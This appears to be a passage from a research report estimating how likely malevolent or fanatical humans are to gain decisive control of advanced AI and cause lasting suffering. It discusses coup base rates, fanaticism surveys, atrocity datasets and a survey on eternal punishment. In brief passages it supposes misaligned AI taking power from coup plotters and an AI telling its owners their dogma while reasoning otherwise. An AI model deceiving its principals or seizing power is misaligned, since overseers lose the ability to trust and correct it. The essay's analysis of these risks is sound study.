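The larger difficulty is that past plots depended on human cooperation. The record is fairly good evidence that there will always be people who want to seize power and are in a position to try. The success rate is much weaker evidence of how future attempts would go, because it reflects how often soldiers and officials went along, and automated forces could make their cooperation unnecessary. The number of attempts would probably change too, because a general who does not plot today for fear that his officers would arrest him might plot if he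 had no officers. Automation could also lower the success rate, if the people who procured the machines made sure that no single person could command them.

World domination has no successful cases at all. The Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people, and communist regimes together governed about a third in the mid-1980s, but no state has ruled everyone. Statisticians have ways to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses one of them to estimate the chance that a threatening new invention causes human extinction. He begins with a standard assumption about the unknown rate, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and updates it on the evidence. If an event has not happened in n trials, the estimated probability for the next trial is

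0.5 / (n + 1).

The estimate for world domination depends on what counts as a trial. If the trials are the 50 centuries since the first large states, the formula gives 1% for the coming century. If they are, say, ten states that once had a commanding military lead, it gives 4.5% for the next such state. If they are 1,000 ambitious rulers, it gives 0.05% for the next one. We cannot tell from history which of these most resembles a government or company with a long lead in AI. Freitas-Groff had the same problem estimating what share of humanity's resources superhuman AI systems would end up controlling. His comparison classes, which include dominant species, governments and earlier inventions, gave estimates from 5% to 60%.

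### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Averaging makes sense when several people have estimated the probability of the same event. These estimates concern different events.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Compared with decisive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts 1,000 years or more | Next 1,000 years | 5% | Narrower: must be global, totalitarian and lasting |
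| Clare, for 80,000 Hours | Someone uses new technology to entrench their rule | About a century | 0.3% | Narrower: must be lasting |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime holds part of the universe and causes astronomical suffering | Indefinite | Perhaps over 1% | Narrower: includes character and suffering |
| Saeri and colleagues | Concentrated power or unfairly shared benefits cause catastrophic harm | Five years | 18%, or 11% with precautions | Mostly wider: includes economic damage |
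| Davidson | A coup that relies on AI | 30 years | About 10% | Wider in that one country is enough, narrower in that it leaves out existing autocrats |

The average of 0.3%, 5%, 10% and 18% is 8.3%, but that average is not the probability of any event. We also can't put all the figures on the same timescale by assuming a constant yearly risk. If Davidson is right, most of the danger falls in the years when AI first becomes extremely powerful, before society has had time to adapt, so the estimate for a given period depends heavily on whether it includes those years.

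A coup might also fall short of decisive control. The plotters might seize a country with no influence elsewhere, be defeated by a rival power, or lose control to their own AI. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. They have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use other people to watch it. The probability of human control therefore depends on the probability of AI takeover, and an estimator should subtract the coups that end in one. For example, if an AI-enabled coup happened in 10% of futures and the AI kept power in a quarter of those, human plotters would hold power in 7.5% of futures.

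### A range to carry forward

If transformative AI arrives this century, a defensible range for the probability that some person or small group gains decisive control of it is 1% to 10%. This range covers all human controllers combined, so estimates for separate controllers have to add up to a total within it. Multiplying the range by the probability that transformative AI arrives this century gives the unconditional estimate.

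The low end comes from Clare's numbers. If technology makes it possible to entrench a regime, the other two factors multiply to 25% × 5%, or 1.25%. Clare's estimate is for a regime that lasts, which decisive control does not require, so the probability of decisive control should be at least as high for anyone who accepts these numbers. His earlier figure of 1 in 30,000 doesn't justify a lower estimate, because it was for a regime that ruled the whole world forever.

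The high end is Davidson's 10%, after corrections that roughly offset each other. Excluding failed coups, coups confined to minor countries and coups that hand power to an AI lowers the figure. Including autocrats who need no coup, oligarchs who work behind the scenes, and the decades after the 30-year period raises it. Nobody has measured any of these corrections. The 18% from the expert survey does not justify a higher limit, because an unknown part of it comes from economic damage.

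People with strong views about how AI will develop could reasonably choose an estimate outside the range. If one project were certain to pull far ahead, 20% might be too low. If competitors always caught up within weeks and governments watched one another closely, the figure could be well below 1%, although several rulers might then each control part of the world permanently.

Expected suffering is proportional to this probability, so an estimator who needs a single number should use the average of the plausible values rather than the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. If 1%, 3% and 10% seem equally likely to be right, the average is about 5%, while the logarithmic midpoint is about 3%. The three values can be averaged because they are all estimates of the probability of the same event.

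## How likely those in control are to be malevolent or fanatical

The next factor, P(t | C), is the probability that whoever gains decisive control is malevolent or fanatical. Nobody appears to have published a figure for it. One can estimate it from the share of contenders who are malevolent or fanatical and how much more likely they are than others to win.

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

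odds that the winner is of type t = odds that a contender is of type t × k.

Here k, the selection ratio, is a type-t contender's chance of winning divided by an ordinary contender's. If 2% of contenders are malevolent and each is five times as likely to win as an ordinary contender, the odds that the winner is malevolent rise from 2 to 98 to 10 to 98, a probability of about 9%. The ratio combines how often people try with how often their attempts succeed. Malevolent contenders who try twice as often as ordinary ones, and succeed 2.5 times as often per attempt, have a ratio of 5.

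| Share of contenders who are malevolent or fanatical | Share of winners if k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |

The estimator has to decide who counts as a contender before choosing the share with dark traits or the ratio k. If every adult counts, k must cover the whole climb from ordinary life to the top of a government or an AI company. If only current heads of governments and companies count, the share already reflects the fact that dark traits helped some of them get there. Combining that share with a k for the whole climb would count the same advantage twice.

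### Dark traits among rulers

The 2% in the example is invented. Althaus and Baumann give evidence that the selection ratio for malevolent people is above 1, but little evidence of its size. Besides Hitler, Mao and Stalin, they list Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot as dictators with clearly elevated dark traits. They think such people might be over-represented among business, military and political leaders.

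A list of terrible dictators cannot show how common malevolence is among rulers, because it leaves out the other rulers. The list of autocrats who governed fairly well, such as Atatürk and Juan Carlos I of Spain, is just as hand-picked. A proper estimate would need people to rate the malevolence of a random sample of rulers without knowing what those rulers went on to do.

The ratio also depends on how people reach power. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders chosen by lottery or birth would be as likely to be malevolent as everyone else, a ratio of 1. Good selection procedures could lower it below 1. Revolutions and lawless politics probably raise it well above 1, since people who hesitate to murder or betray are at a disadvantage. As with fanatics, the ratio should therefore be higher for people who seize control by force.

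People often fail to notice malevolence in time to stop it. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill said Chamberlain had been wrong to do so, but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin. Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomacy. But a contender who can seem kind to voters, colleagues and allies avoids much of the disadvantage of a reputation for cruelty.

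### How many fanatics there are

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6% to 12% of humanity, could plausibly qualify as fanatics. No survey measures all three fanatical traits together, so the estimate is based mostly on support for ideological violence. Althaus et al. reason that people rarely endorse such violence unless they are sure of their beliefs and hate the victims.

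| Group | People counted as fanatical | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | Surveys in 19 African countries, which suggest that about 15% of Christians there think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is often or sometimes justified; US surveys on religion and law |
| Radical Islamists | About 400 million | Surveys in 39 countries, which suggest that about 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam and 150 million think suicide bombing is sometimes or often justified |
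| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little usable data |
| Radical communists and other left-wing extremists | 5–50 million | A guess that 5% to 25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers, plus smaller movements |

The four rows add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion. The published range is lower because some people belong to more than one group. As a check, Althaus and his co-authors cite Gallup polls from 2008 to 2010, which imply that about 760 million adults thought it sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to kill civilians. This agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it appears, because someone can think such killing is justified in rare cases without believing in an infallible authority or an irredeemably evil enemy. The polls also share the weaknesses of the surveys behind the table.

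Some of the survey questions fit the definition badly. About 50 million Americans agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society, but that question does not mention violence. The authors set aside another American survey, in which 40 million people said that patriots might have to resort to violence to save the country, because many respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary war. People may also endorse violence to a pollster that they would never support in practice, or hide views that they know others condemn. Most of the surveys are 10 to 20 years old.

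For P(t | C), the bigger problem is that the count covers humanity rather than the people who could control advanced AI. Most of those counted live far from the governments and companies building it. Althaus and his co-authors identify only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. They find some worrying tendencies in larger states, including China and Russia, but judge these states far from truly fanatical.

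If control of AI depends mainly on states' resources today, the share of fanatics among contenders is closer to 0.5% than 10%. That figure leaves out fanatics who work inside other governments or AI companies, or who might take over a powerful state before transformative AI arrives. The share of the world under fanatical rule can also change quickly. At communism's peak, communist states contained more than a third of humanity, though not all of their governments were fanatical at the time. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. The 0.5% figure is therefore a better guide if transformative AI arrives in five years than if it arrives in fifty.

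### What the record of atrocities shows

Althaus and his co-authors also compiled a dataset of 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these killed about 266 million people, and the ten worst account for 181 million, or 68%. Althaus and his co-authors see fanaticism as a major driver of eight of these ten, meaning that it was among the handful of most important causes. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China whose rebel leader claimed to be a messiah, and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The two exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. They think fanaticism was plausibly the single most important cause of only some of the ten, especially the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

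They then sorted the deaths by the killers' motives, using only events that killed more than 500,000 people, which total 253 million deaths. Fanatical actors account for 174 million of these (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The other 39 million or so fall into neither category. By type of government, totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

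The 69% is the share of deaths that fanatics caused, so an estimator should not use it as the probability that a ruler is a fanatic. A small number of extremely destructive rulers could account for it. If fanatics made up a tenth of the world's rulers in those two centuries, each would have caused, on average, about 20 times as many deaths as a non-fanatical ruler. The record is therefore mainly evidence of how much harm fanatics do once in power, which belongs in a later factor. Entering 69% here and then assuming that fanatics cause far more suffering than others would count the same deaths twice.

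The historical record supports assuming that fanatical rulers were already fanatics before they took power. Hitler set out his racial certainties and his readiness for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took office, and Lenin called for a war of extermination in 1906. If fanaticism usually developed only in office, we could learn little about the winners by counting fanatics among the contenders.

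### The choices behind the dataset

The totals depend on several decisions about what to count. Althaus and his co-authors counted only intentional killing, so they had to judge the motives behind famines. They included the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They left out the famines in British India, which killed about 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they judged those deaths unintended.

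They were less strict about the nineteenth century, when record-keeping was poorer, and also counted deaths from hunger and disease in the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another civil conflict in China) and the Congo. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese wars. They also split the Second World War into three entries. Their starting date of 1800 excludes most of the deaths in the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. They acknowledge that they are not historians.

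Splitting World War II into three entries can affect the count of eight fanatical atrocities out of ten, because all three are classed as fanatical. Merging them would leave six fanatical atrocities and two others, and the total would be six to eight depending on which two entries were added to complete the ten. Muehlhauser's spreadsheet of atrocities, compiled from a list by Matthew White, enters the war as one event with 66 million deaths. Adjusting for world population would also change the list. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 6 million people when the world had only about a billion, and Althaus and his co-authors say that including them would probably reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven.

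Estimates for the Taiping Rebellion vary so much that they can change the totals. The usual figure is over 20 million, but Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million casualties. The rebels can also be classified either as religious fanatics or as revolutionaries with real grievances. Kikuchi recounts in *The Intolerant Ideology of the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom* that researchers once treated the movement as a precursor of the Chinese Revolution, while Chinese intellectuals have more recently criticised its destructiveness.

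The table below shows the share of deaths attributed to fanatics under different choices. The calculations start from 174 million out of 253 million deaths and assume that the original entry for the Taiping Rebellion was 20 million.

| Change to the dataset | Share of deaths due to fanatics |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Taiping Rebellion killed 70 million | 74% |
| Taiping Rebellion was not fanatical | 61% |
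| Taiping Rebellion killed 70 million and was not fanatical | 51% |
| Add the famines in British India, and the Great Leap Forward as fanatical | 66% |
| Add the same famines, with neither as fanatical | 56% |

None of these changes brings the share below half, so the finding that fanatics caused a very large part of the deaths holds under each of them.

### Objections from readers

Some readers suspected circular reasoning, since anyone who looks only at deliberate mass killing might expect to find fanatics behind it. Althaus replied that people also kill deliberately for strategic advantage, resources or personal megalomania, as they did in two of the ten worst cases. The result is therefore not true by definition. He added that including famines would not change the result much, since ideological zeal drove the Great Leap Forward even though its planners did not intend the deaths.

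That reply answers the charge of circularity, but the filter still removes most harm that rulers cause through negligence or indifference. Even if technology makes such harm easier to prevent, as Althaus expects, indifferent rulers may choose not to prevent it. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about how much suffering non-fanatical rulers would cause.

Another reader argued that people commit atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols wanted an empire and did not need to think their enemies evil. Muehlhauser's spreadsheet lists about 40 million deaths for Genghis Khan's conquests, which would put them among the worst atrocities ever, but they happened six centuries before the dataset begins. The reader thought that ideology generally makes little difference to how many people die, and that Germany's grievances after the First World War might have led to war even without it.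 The reader accepted that ideology was to blame for some atrocities, such as Stalin's Great Purge, but thought that the main cause of the others was an imbalance of power, as in the European conquest of the Americas and Africa.

Althaus answered that Genghis Khan may have believed he had a divine right to rule the world. The reader objected that the early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions. Althaus's more important reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and might be willing to bargain. He also argued that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were among the most peaceful in modern history. He thinks the values of whoever holds power are what matter.

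The American example is weaker than it seems. The United States dominated other countries, but elections, courts and a free press limited its own leaders, so we can learn little from the period about a ruler whom nobody can restrain. The reader wanted power spread out because he feared that even a benevolent power could change its values. He also thinks that unchecked ordinary rulers would do a great deal of harm. If he is right, the probability of decisive control matters more than the type of person who gains it, and the excess suffering due to malevolence or fanaticism is smaller than the dataset suggests.

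The category of fanaticism can also stretch to fit awkward cases. When a reader cited the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with Western encouragement, as violence that liberal states supported, Althaus attributed it largely to fanatical anti-communism. That may be correct, but if most ideological killing counts as fanatical, fewer atrocities could count against the claim that fanatics cause most of them.

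### Deaths and suffering

Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that death counts are a poor measure of suffering, but they used them because deaths are easier to count than misery. Their example is North Korea, where the regime has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people live in poverty and fear. Nearly half the population is malnourished, and the state runs prison camps in which guards torture inmates and force them to work.

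The dead can be a small fraction of an atrocity's victims. Estimates based on Chinese county and city annals put the Cultural Revolution's deaths at 1.1 to 1.6 million and its direct victims of political persecution at 22 to 30 million, or roughly 20 victims for every death. A regime with advanced technology could widen this gap by keeping its victims alive. If past rulers are ranked by how many people they killed, those who most resemble the worst future controller could therefore rank low. The authors think torture is plausibly the most relevant kind of harm for suffering risks, but they have no dataset of it.

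### Whether fanatics are likelier to win

Fanatics have handicaps that malevolent people do not necessarily share, most obviously a weak starting position. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that liberal democracies produce about 75% of the world's output, and the leading AI companies are in the United States. But someone who has already given fanatics a small share of the contenders for this reason should not also lower the selection ratio for it.

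Two other handicaps do belong in the ratio. Dogma leads to bad decisions, as when the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics" and drove out scientists who then worked for Germany's enemies. Intolerance also makes allies hard to find, since each fanatical movement regards the others, and most moderates, as evil.

Fanaticism does not always prevent technical progress or cooperation. Fanatical regimes have built advanced weapons by keeping dogma out of military research, as the Nazis did with the V-2 rocket, or by stealing technology from open societies. Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years. AI might make dogma more or less of a handicap. Fanatics who make their AI systems confirm their worldview could lose to rivals whose systems reason accurately, but a system could also learn to repeat the dogma to its owners while reasoning accurately about whatever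 matters for winning.

Fanatics also have advantages in gaining power. Althaus and his co-authors find that most came to power by leading violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. After a failed coup in 1923, Hitler combined elections with street violence. Certainty and loyalty help a small group act together, and its members may be willing to die. They will also do things their opponents refuse to do, such as sending children to war, as Iran did in the 1980s, or building banned biological weapons, as the Soviet Union did.

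Having few scruples does not always help a regime. Experiments on unwilling human subjects, for example, have reportedly never given one a large advantage. But authoritarian states do tend to invest more in weapons, and full democracies spend about 40% less on their militaries on average. Autocrats can also plan for decades without facing voters, though Hitler and Mao were often impatient.

Poor reasoning and a lack of allies do the most damage in a long rivalry between states, where research, trade and alliances have time to matter, so a ratio below 1 is reasonable there. A willingness to attempt coups and few moral limits help most in a short struggle inside a state or company that already leads in AI, which makes a ratio above 1 reasonable. Even in the short struggle, the ratio might not be far above 1, since people also attempt coups out of ordinary ambition, and Althaus and his co-authors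 add that AI could let less ruthless people attempt them.

Malevolent people who are not fanatics avoid most of the handicaps that fanatics face. They can change their stated beliefs, work with anyone who is useful and hide their contempt. Their selection ratio is therefore probably higher than that of fanatics, although dark traits such as impulsiveness ruin many careers.

### Low, middle and high cases

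The shares and ratios in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them among contenders for advanced AI. The share of fanatics among contenders ranges from 1% to 5%, between the 0.5% of world output that clearly fanatical states control and the 6% to 12% of humanity in the survey-based count. The last column assumes half of the fanatics who win are also malevolent. This may be too few, because Althaus and his co-authors say the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have highly elevated dark traits.

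| Case | Malevolent contenders | Their k | Malevolent winners | Fanatical contenders | Their k | Fanatical winners | Winners who are either or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2 | 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Middle | 2% | 5 | 9% | 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 11% |
| High | 5% | 5 | 21% | 5% | 3 | 14% | 28% |

The middle case depends mostly on malevolence, for which the evidence is thinnest. If the true ratio for malevolent people were 2 instead of 5, the middle figure would fall from 11% to about 5%.

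All three cases describe people when they gain control, and power may change them afterwards. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that power corrupts, and accept that people who rise to the top of an autocracy may become more malevolent. If one in ten of the controllers who started out ordinary became malevolent during a long rule, the middle figure would rise from 11% to about 20%.

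## Whether those in control would choose lasting suffering

The third factor in the product, P(L | C, t), is the probability that a malevolent or fanatical controller causes lasting suffering. It depends largely on how many such people want suffering for its own sake. Sadists want it because they enjoy other people's pain, and retributivists because they think wrongdoers deserve it. In contrast, a tyrant who tortures opponents only to frighten the rest has no reason to continue once nobody opposes him.

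A sadist needs victims only while he can enjoy their pain, so his motive ends with his death, unless technology lets him live indefinitely. A retributivist who believes in eternal punishment wants it to continue whether or not he is watching. But a retributivist needs victims he considers guilty, while a sadist could create new ones. The two motives can also occur in one person. The overview *What is malevolence?* counts vengefulness, which it connects with retributivism, as a dark trait, and notes that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. A sadist may prefer an ideology in which his victims deserve their pain, because it lets him think well of himself.

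History is little help in estimating how likely those in control would be to choose lasting suffering. The Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison Tuol Sleng all used systematic torture. Deterrence and forced confessions explain much of it, but Althaus and his co-authors think the cruelty often exceeded what those purposes required, which suggests a wish to punish. However, no ruler has ever had the means to prolong a victim's suffering indefinitely, so we cannot count how many would have done so.

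### A survey about eternal punishment

The best available evidence is a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which Althaus and his co-authors report in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They had originally thought it far-fetched that anyone would want to build a permanent hell. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

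- "Create hell": if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever.
- "Want system": the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- "Would create system": the participant would personally create such a system if they could.

Two more questions tested whether participants meant their answers. For "duration", participants chose how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from 11 options that ended with "Forever". For "proportion", they used a slider to give the percentage of the world's people they thought deserved unbearable pain forever. The combined measure counts participants as "consistent and concerning" on a statement if they rated it 5 or higher, chose "Forever", and put the proportion at 1% (about 80 million people) or more.

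The analysis kept 1,084 participants, about a third of the sample. It left out anyone who failed an attention check, did not report answering with complete honesty, or gave an invalid age. Participants had also said what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers removed those whose two percentages added up to more than 110%, which allowed 10 points for arithmetic errors.

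| Statement | Combined measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Combined measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreement alone: US, UK | Agreement alone: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| Want system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |
| Would create system | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |

More than half of the participants in the analysis thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more. These views do not seem to require religion, since China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the group where they are more common.

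Agreement with "create hell" correlated with sadism at 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers measured sadism with the ASP-8, a short questionnaire they chose because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer. Agreement with "create hell" also correlated with several items about fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. The strongest of these correlations was with the view that society should always uphold the participant's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree with them.

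### What the answers are worth

Random clicking cannot explain most of these figures. A participant who clicked at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in 11, and almost always put the slider at 1% or more, so they would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, says the combined figures held up when she included everyone who had failed the checks.

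People who answer carelessly but in a consistent pattern are a bigger problem. Someone who agrees with every statement and picks the last option in a list would meet two of the three conditions. The 110% rule catches participants who drag both sliders to the top, but not those who leave them near the bottom.

The answers were inconsistent. In the Pakistani sample, for example, about 51% agreed that people should create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some participants may have valued hell as a deterrent. Only 13% of the people surveyed in Pakistan met the criteria for inclusion, so those included may differ from the rest in other ways too.

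The differences between countries are weaker evidence than the overall level. The researchers recruited their main British and American samples through the online platform Prolific, and the Chinese, Pakistani, Saudi and Turkish samples through another, Positly. About 39% of the Americans on Prolific called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of a separate American sample on Positly, a figure much closer to those in representative surveys. The choice of platform may therefore explain some of the gap between countries. Translation could also have changed the meaning of the questions, although professional translators worked on them. Results were similar but slightly less retributive in a stricter analysis of 748 people, which also required fluency in the survey language, serious written answers and percentages totalling no more than 100%.

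Even careful participants may not mean what they say. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that some people read the statements quickly and took them to be asking whether they dislike evil people. Criminologists have criticised abstract questions about punishment as vague and biased. *The authoritarian personality model of punitiveness is inconsistent in predicting punishment preferences* therefore uses sentencing vignettes, or short descriptions of particular crimes, with a representative sample from six countries. The statements about hell describe no crime, so a participant who was thinking of Hitler could agree without wanting the same for a thief. Strong feelings about Hitler need not lead to action either. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky has published a detailed fantasy about tormenting him, but insists he would never want to carry it out.

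Answering quickly may also make survey responses harsher. *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* examines the hypothesis that people's first reaction to a crime is retributive and that they need slower thought to override it. If this is correct, people hurrying through a paid survey would seem more retributive than they would be after reflection, whereas a ruler could take years to reflect.

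However, Althaus and his co-authors point out that a sufficiently powerful AI might ask its owner what he wants and then do it, so that acting on a preference would take no more effort than answering a survey. People already find it easier to kill from a distance. For example, the crew of the plane that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have brought themselves to kill the city's inhabitants by hand.

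### How much of the result to use

The survey is evidence that some ordinary adults, probably several in a hundred, consistently endorse eternal torment. The 11–14% and 19–25% figures are not estimates of P(L | C, t), because most participants were neither malevolent nor fanatical and none had the power to act.

The correlations help estimate how much higher the rate might be among fanatics. Suppose that 12% of a population endorse eternal punishment, that attitudes follow bell curves, and that the 10% of people with the highest fanaticism scores are the fanatics. With a correlation of 0.25, about 22% of the fanatics would endorse eternal punishment, and with a correlation of 0.37, about 29% would. The true relationship might be stronger, because answers to single questions are noisy, or weaker, because people who agree with everything create correlations between unrelated statements. About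 25% is a reasonable starting estimate for the rate among fanatics.

Nobody has measured what share of these people would act on their answer. If one in ten would, 2.5% of fanatical controllers would choose lasting suffering. If one in three would, the figure is about 8%. If all of them would, it is 25%, which should be close to the highest figure the survey can support. The higher rates in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey do not justify raising it much, since the data from those countries are noisier.

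Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note, argues that people willing to seize the world may be vengeful or sadistic. The second factor already accounts for this, so it is not a reason to raise the figure again.

### Desires that end and desires that grow

Whether a ruler acts on a cruel wish also depends on how much cruelty would satisfy him. Althaus and his co-authors think that most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two, and some with a solar system. People with a moral aim tend to care about the total they achieve, so they can always use more resources. A fanatic might want to rearrange the whole universe to fit his ideology.

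Suppose a ruler controls 1,000 star systems. A sadist who can get nearly all the pleasure he wants from victims in one system would lose almost nothing by leaving the other 999 alone. But a zealot who thinks punishing the last sinner matters as much as punishing the first would lose almost everything he cares about by doing the same.

This difference affects whether a ruler would accept resources in exchange for being less cruel. In a comment on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus imagines a selfish ruler whose way of training AI causes suffering. Altruists could give the ruler resources to switch to a slightly less efficient method that causes much less suffering. A deal would be far harder with someone who values the suffering itself. Althaus and his co-authors expect most malevolent people to be self-centred and opportunistic, and so easier to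 bargain with than fanatics, who may see any compromise as a betrayal.

Trade is a weaker protection than this suggests. The altruists must have something the ruler wants and cannot take. That may be true in a multipolar world, but not under a single ruler with unlimited power. Payments could also encourage cruelty. Althaus and his co-authors cite a warning by the philosopher William MacAskill and the interviewer Rob Wiblin that agents might make themselves value suffering to get better terms.

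The contrast between limited sadists and unlimited zealots has exceptions too. Retributivists run out of people to punish once they have punished everyone they consider guilty, unless their definition of guilt keeps expanding. Althaus and his co-authors describe how this could happen through "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment. Such competition encouraged ever more extreme measures during the French Terror and the Cultural Revolution. In a future purity spiral, anyone who proposed merely executing an enemy might be accused of treason.

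Some people who punish others may have no retributive aim. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani used six economic games to separate the reasons people pay to punish cheats in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*. They note that punishment is consistent with a desire to level payoffs or to improve one's own relative position. A ruler who punished to improve his relative position would have little reason to continue once nobody could rival him.

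### Whether malevolent rulers would make it permanent

Buhler claims that malevolent people are more likely than others to lock in their values. He argues that humble or altruistic people would want an AI they could still correct, because they might be wrong. Someone who carelessly gave an AI arbitrary goals would not go to much trouble to protect those goals from change. A malevolent ruler would have no such restraint, and Buhler expects the resulting regime to be more complete and last longer.

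His historical examples are the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten and the Nazis. Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names that described them as lasting forever. After his death, the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. The Nazis spoke of a "Thousand-Year Reich".

Both examples are better evidence about people with a cause than about cruel people. Akhenaten wanted to establish a religion, and wanting it to last does not show that he was malevolent. Hitler was both malevolent and fanatical, so his case does not show which trait made him want permanence. Althaus and his co-authors argue more directly that fanatics would choose lock-in because someone with absolute moral certainty sees no value in being able to change his mind later. A sadist without an ideology does not need such certainty and may not care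 what happens after he dies.

He might still want to stay alive and in power for as long as possible. If technology let him do so indefinitely, his rule would amount to lock-in even if he never thought about future generations. Many ordinary rulers also want to stay in office, some for fear of punishment if they leave. Well-meaning rulers might lock in their values so that a worse successor could not undo their work. Buhler compares malevolent people with altruists and careless people but leaves out these ambitious or frightened rulers, so the difference between malevolent people and others is probably smaller than he suggests. His claim is plausible for fanatics but weak for people who are only malevolent.

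Buhler also thinks malevolent people are much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than suffering on an astronomical scale, which is a reason to expect less suffering. The historical record is consistent with this, since the worst fanatical regimes mostly killed the people they hated. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. If malevolent people would destroy humanity ten times for every time they created lasting torment, an estimator who counted all 11 catastrophes as torment would overstate its probability by a factor of 11.

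That counterargument loses some force once someone has decisive control. Wars, terrorism and reckless races could kill everyone while power is still contested, but the first factor covers only the futures in which somebody wins. A ruler who has won may want living admirers, servants or victims, though a fanatic may consider death a sufficient punishment. None of the five survey questions offered execution as an alternative to torment, so the answers don't show how many people would prefer execution.

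### Whether reflection would soften a ruler's wishes

Some cruel wishes would probably not survive idealisation, in which an AI serves what its owner would want on reflection. Christianity and Islam both reserve judgment for God, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has advocated building a hell. Most believers would consider building one blasphemy. Both religions have traditions that stress mercy, and some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone. A religious fanatic who understood his tradition better might therefore abandon the idea.

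A ruler whose beliefs changed might also want less punishment, for example after ceasing to believe in free will. *Exploring free will beliefs and attitudes towards punishment* (2026) compared British, Norwegian and Swedish participants and found that those who believed more strongly in free will preferred harsher sentences. Norwegians and Swedes believed in it less than the British did and chose less severe punishments. But this correlation does not show that the belief causes the harshness, since a country's culture and institutions may influence both. Whether people have free will is also a philosophical dispute, so more information would not necessarily settle it.

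Eliezer Yudkowsky has offered another reason for optimism. He suggested that a terrorist group able to build an aligned superintelligence might need enough humility and moral caution to realise that it should extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. Althaus and his co-authors reply that the group might steal or adapt somebody else's work, as fanatical regimes have done with weapons, without becoming any humbler.

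They also ask the reader to imagine a theocratic ruler who gains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him this and make the world match his beliefs instead. The outcome depends on whether the AI's designers give more weight to his wish to know the truth or his wish to be right.

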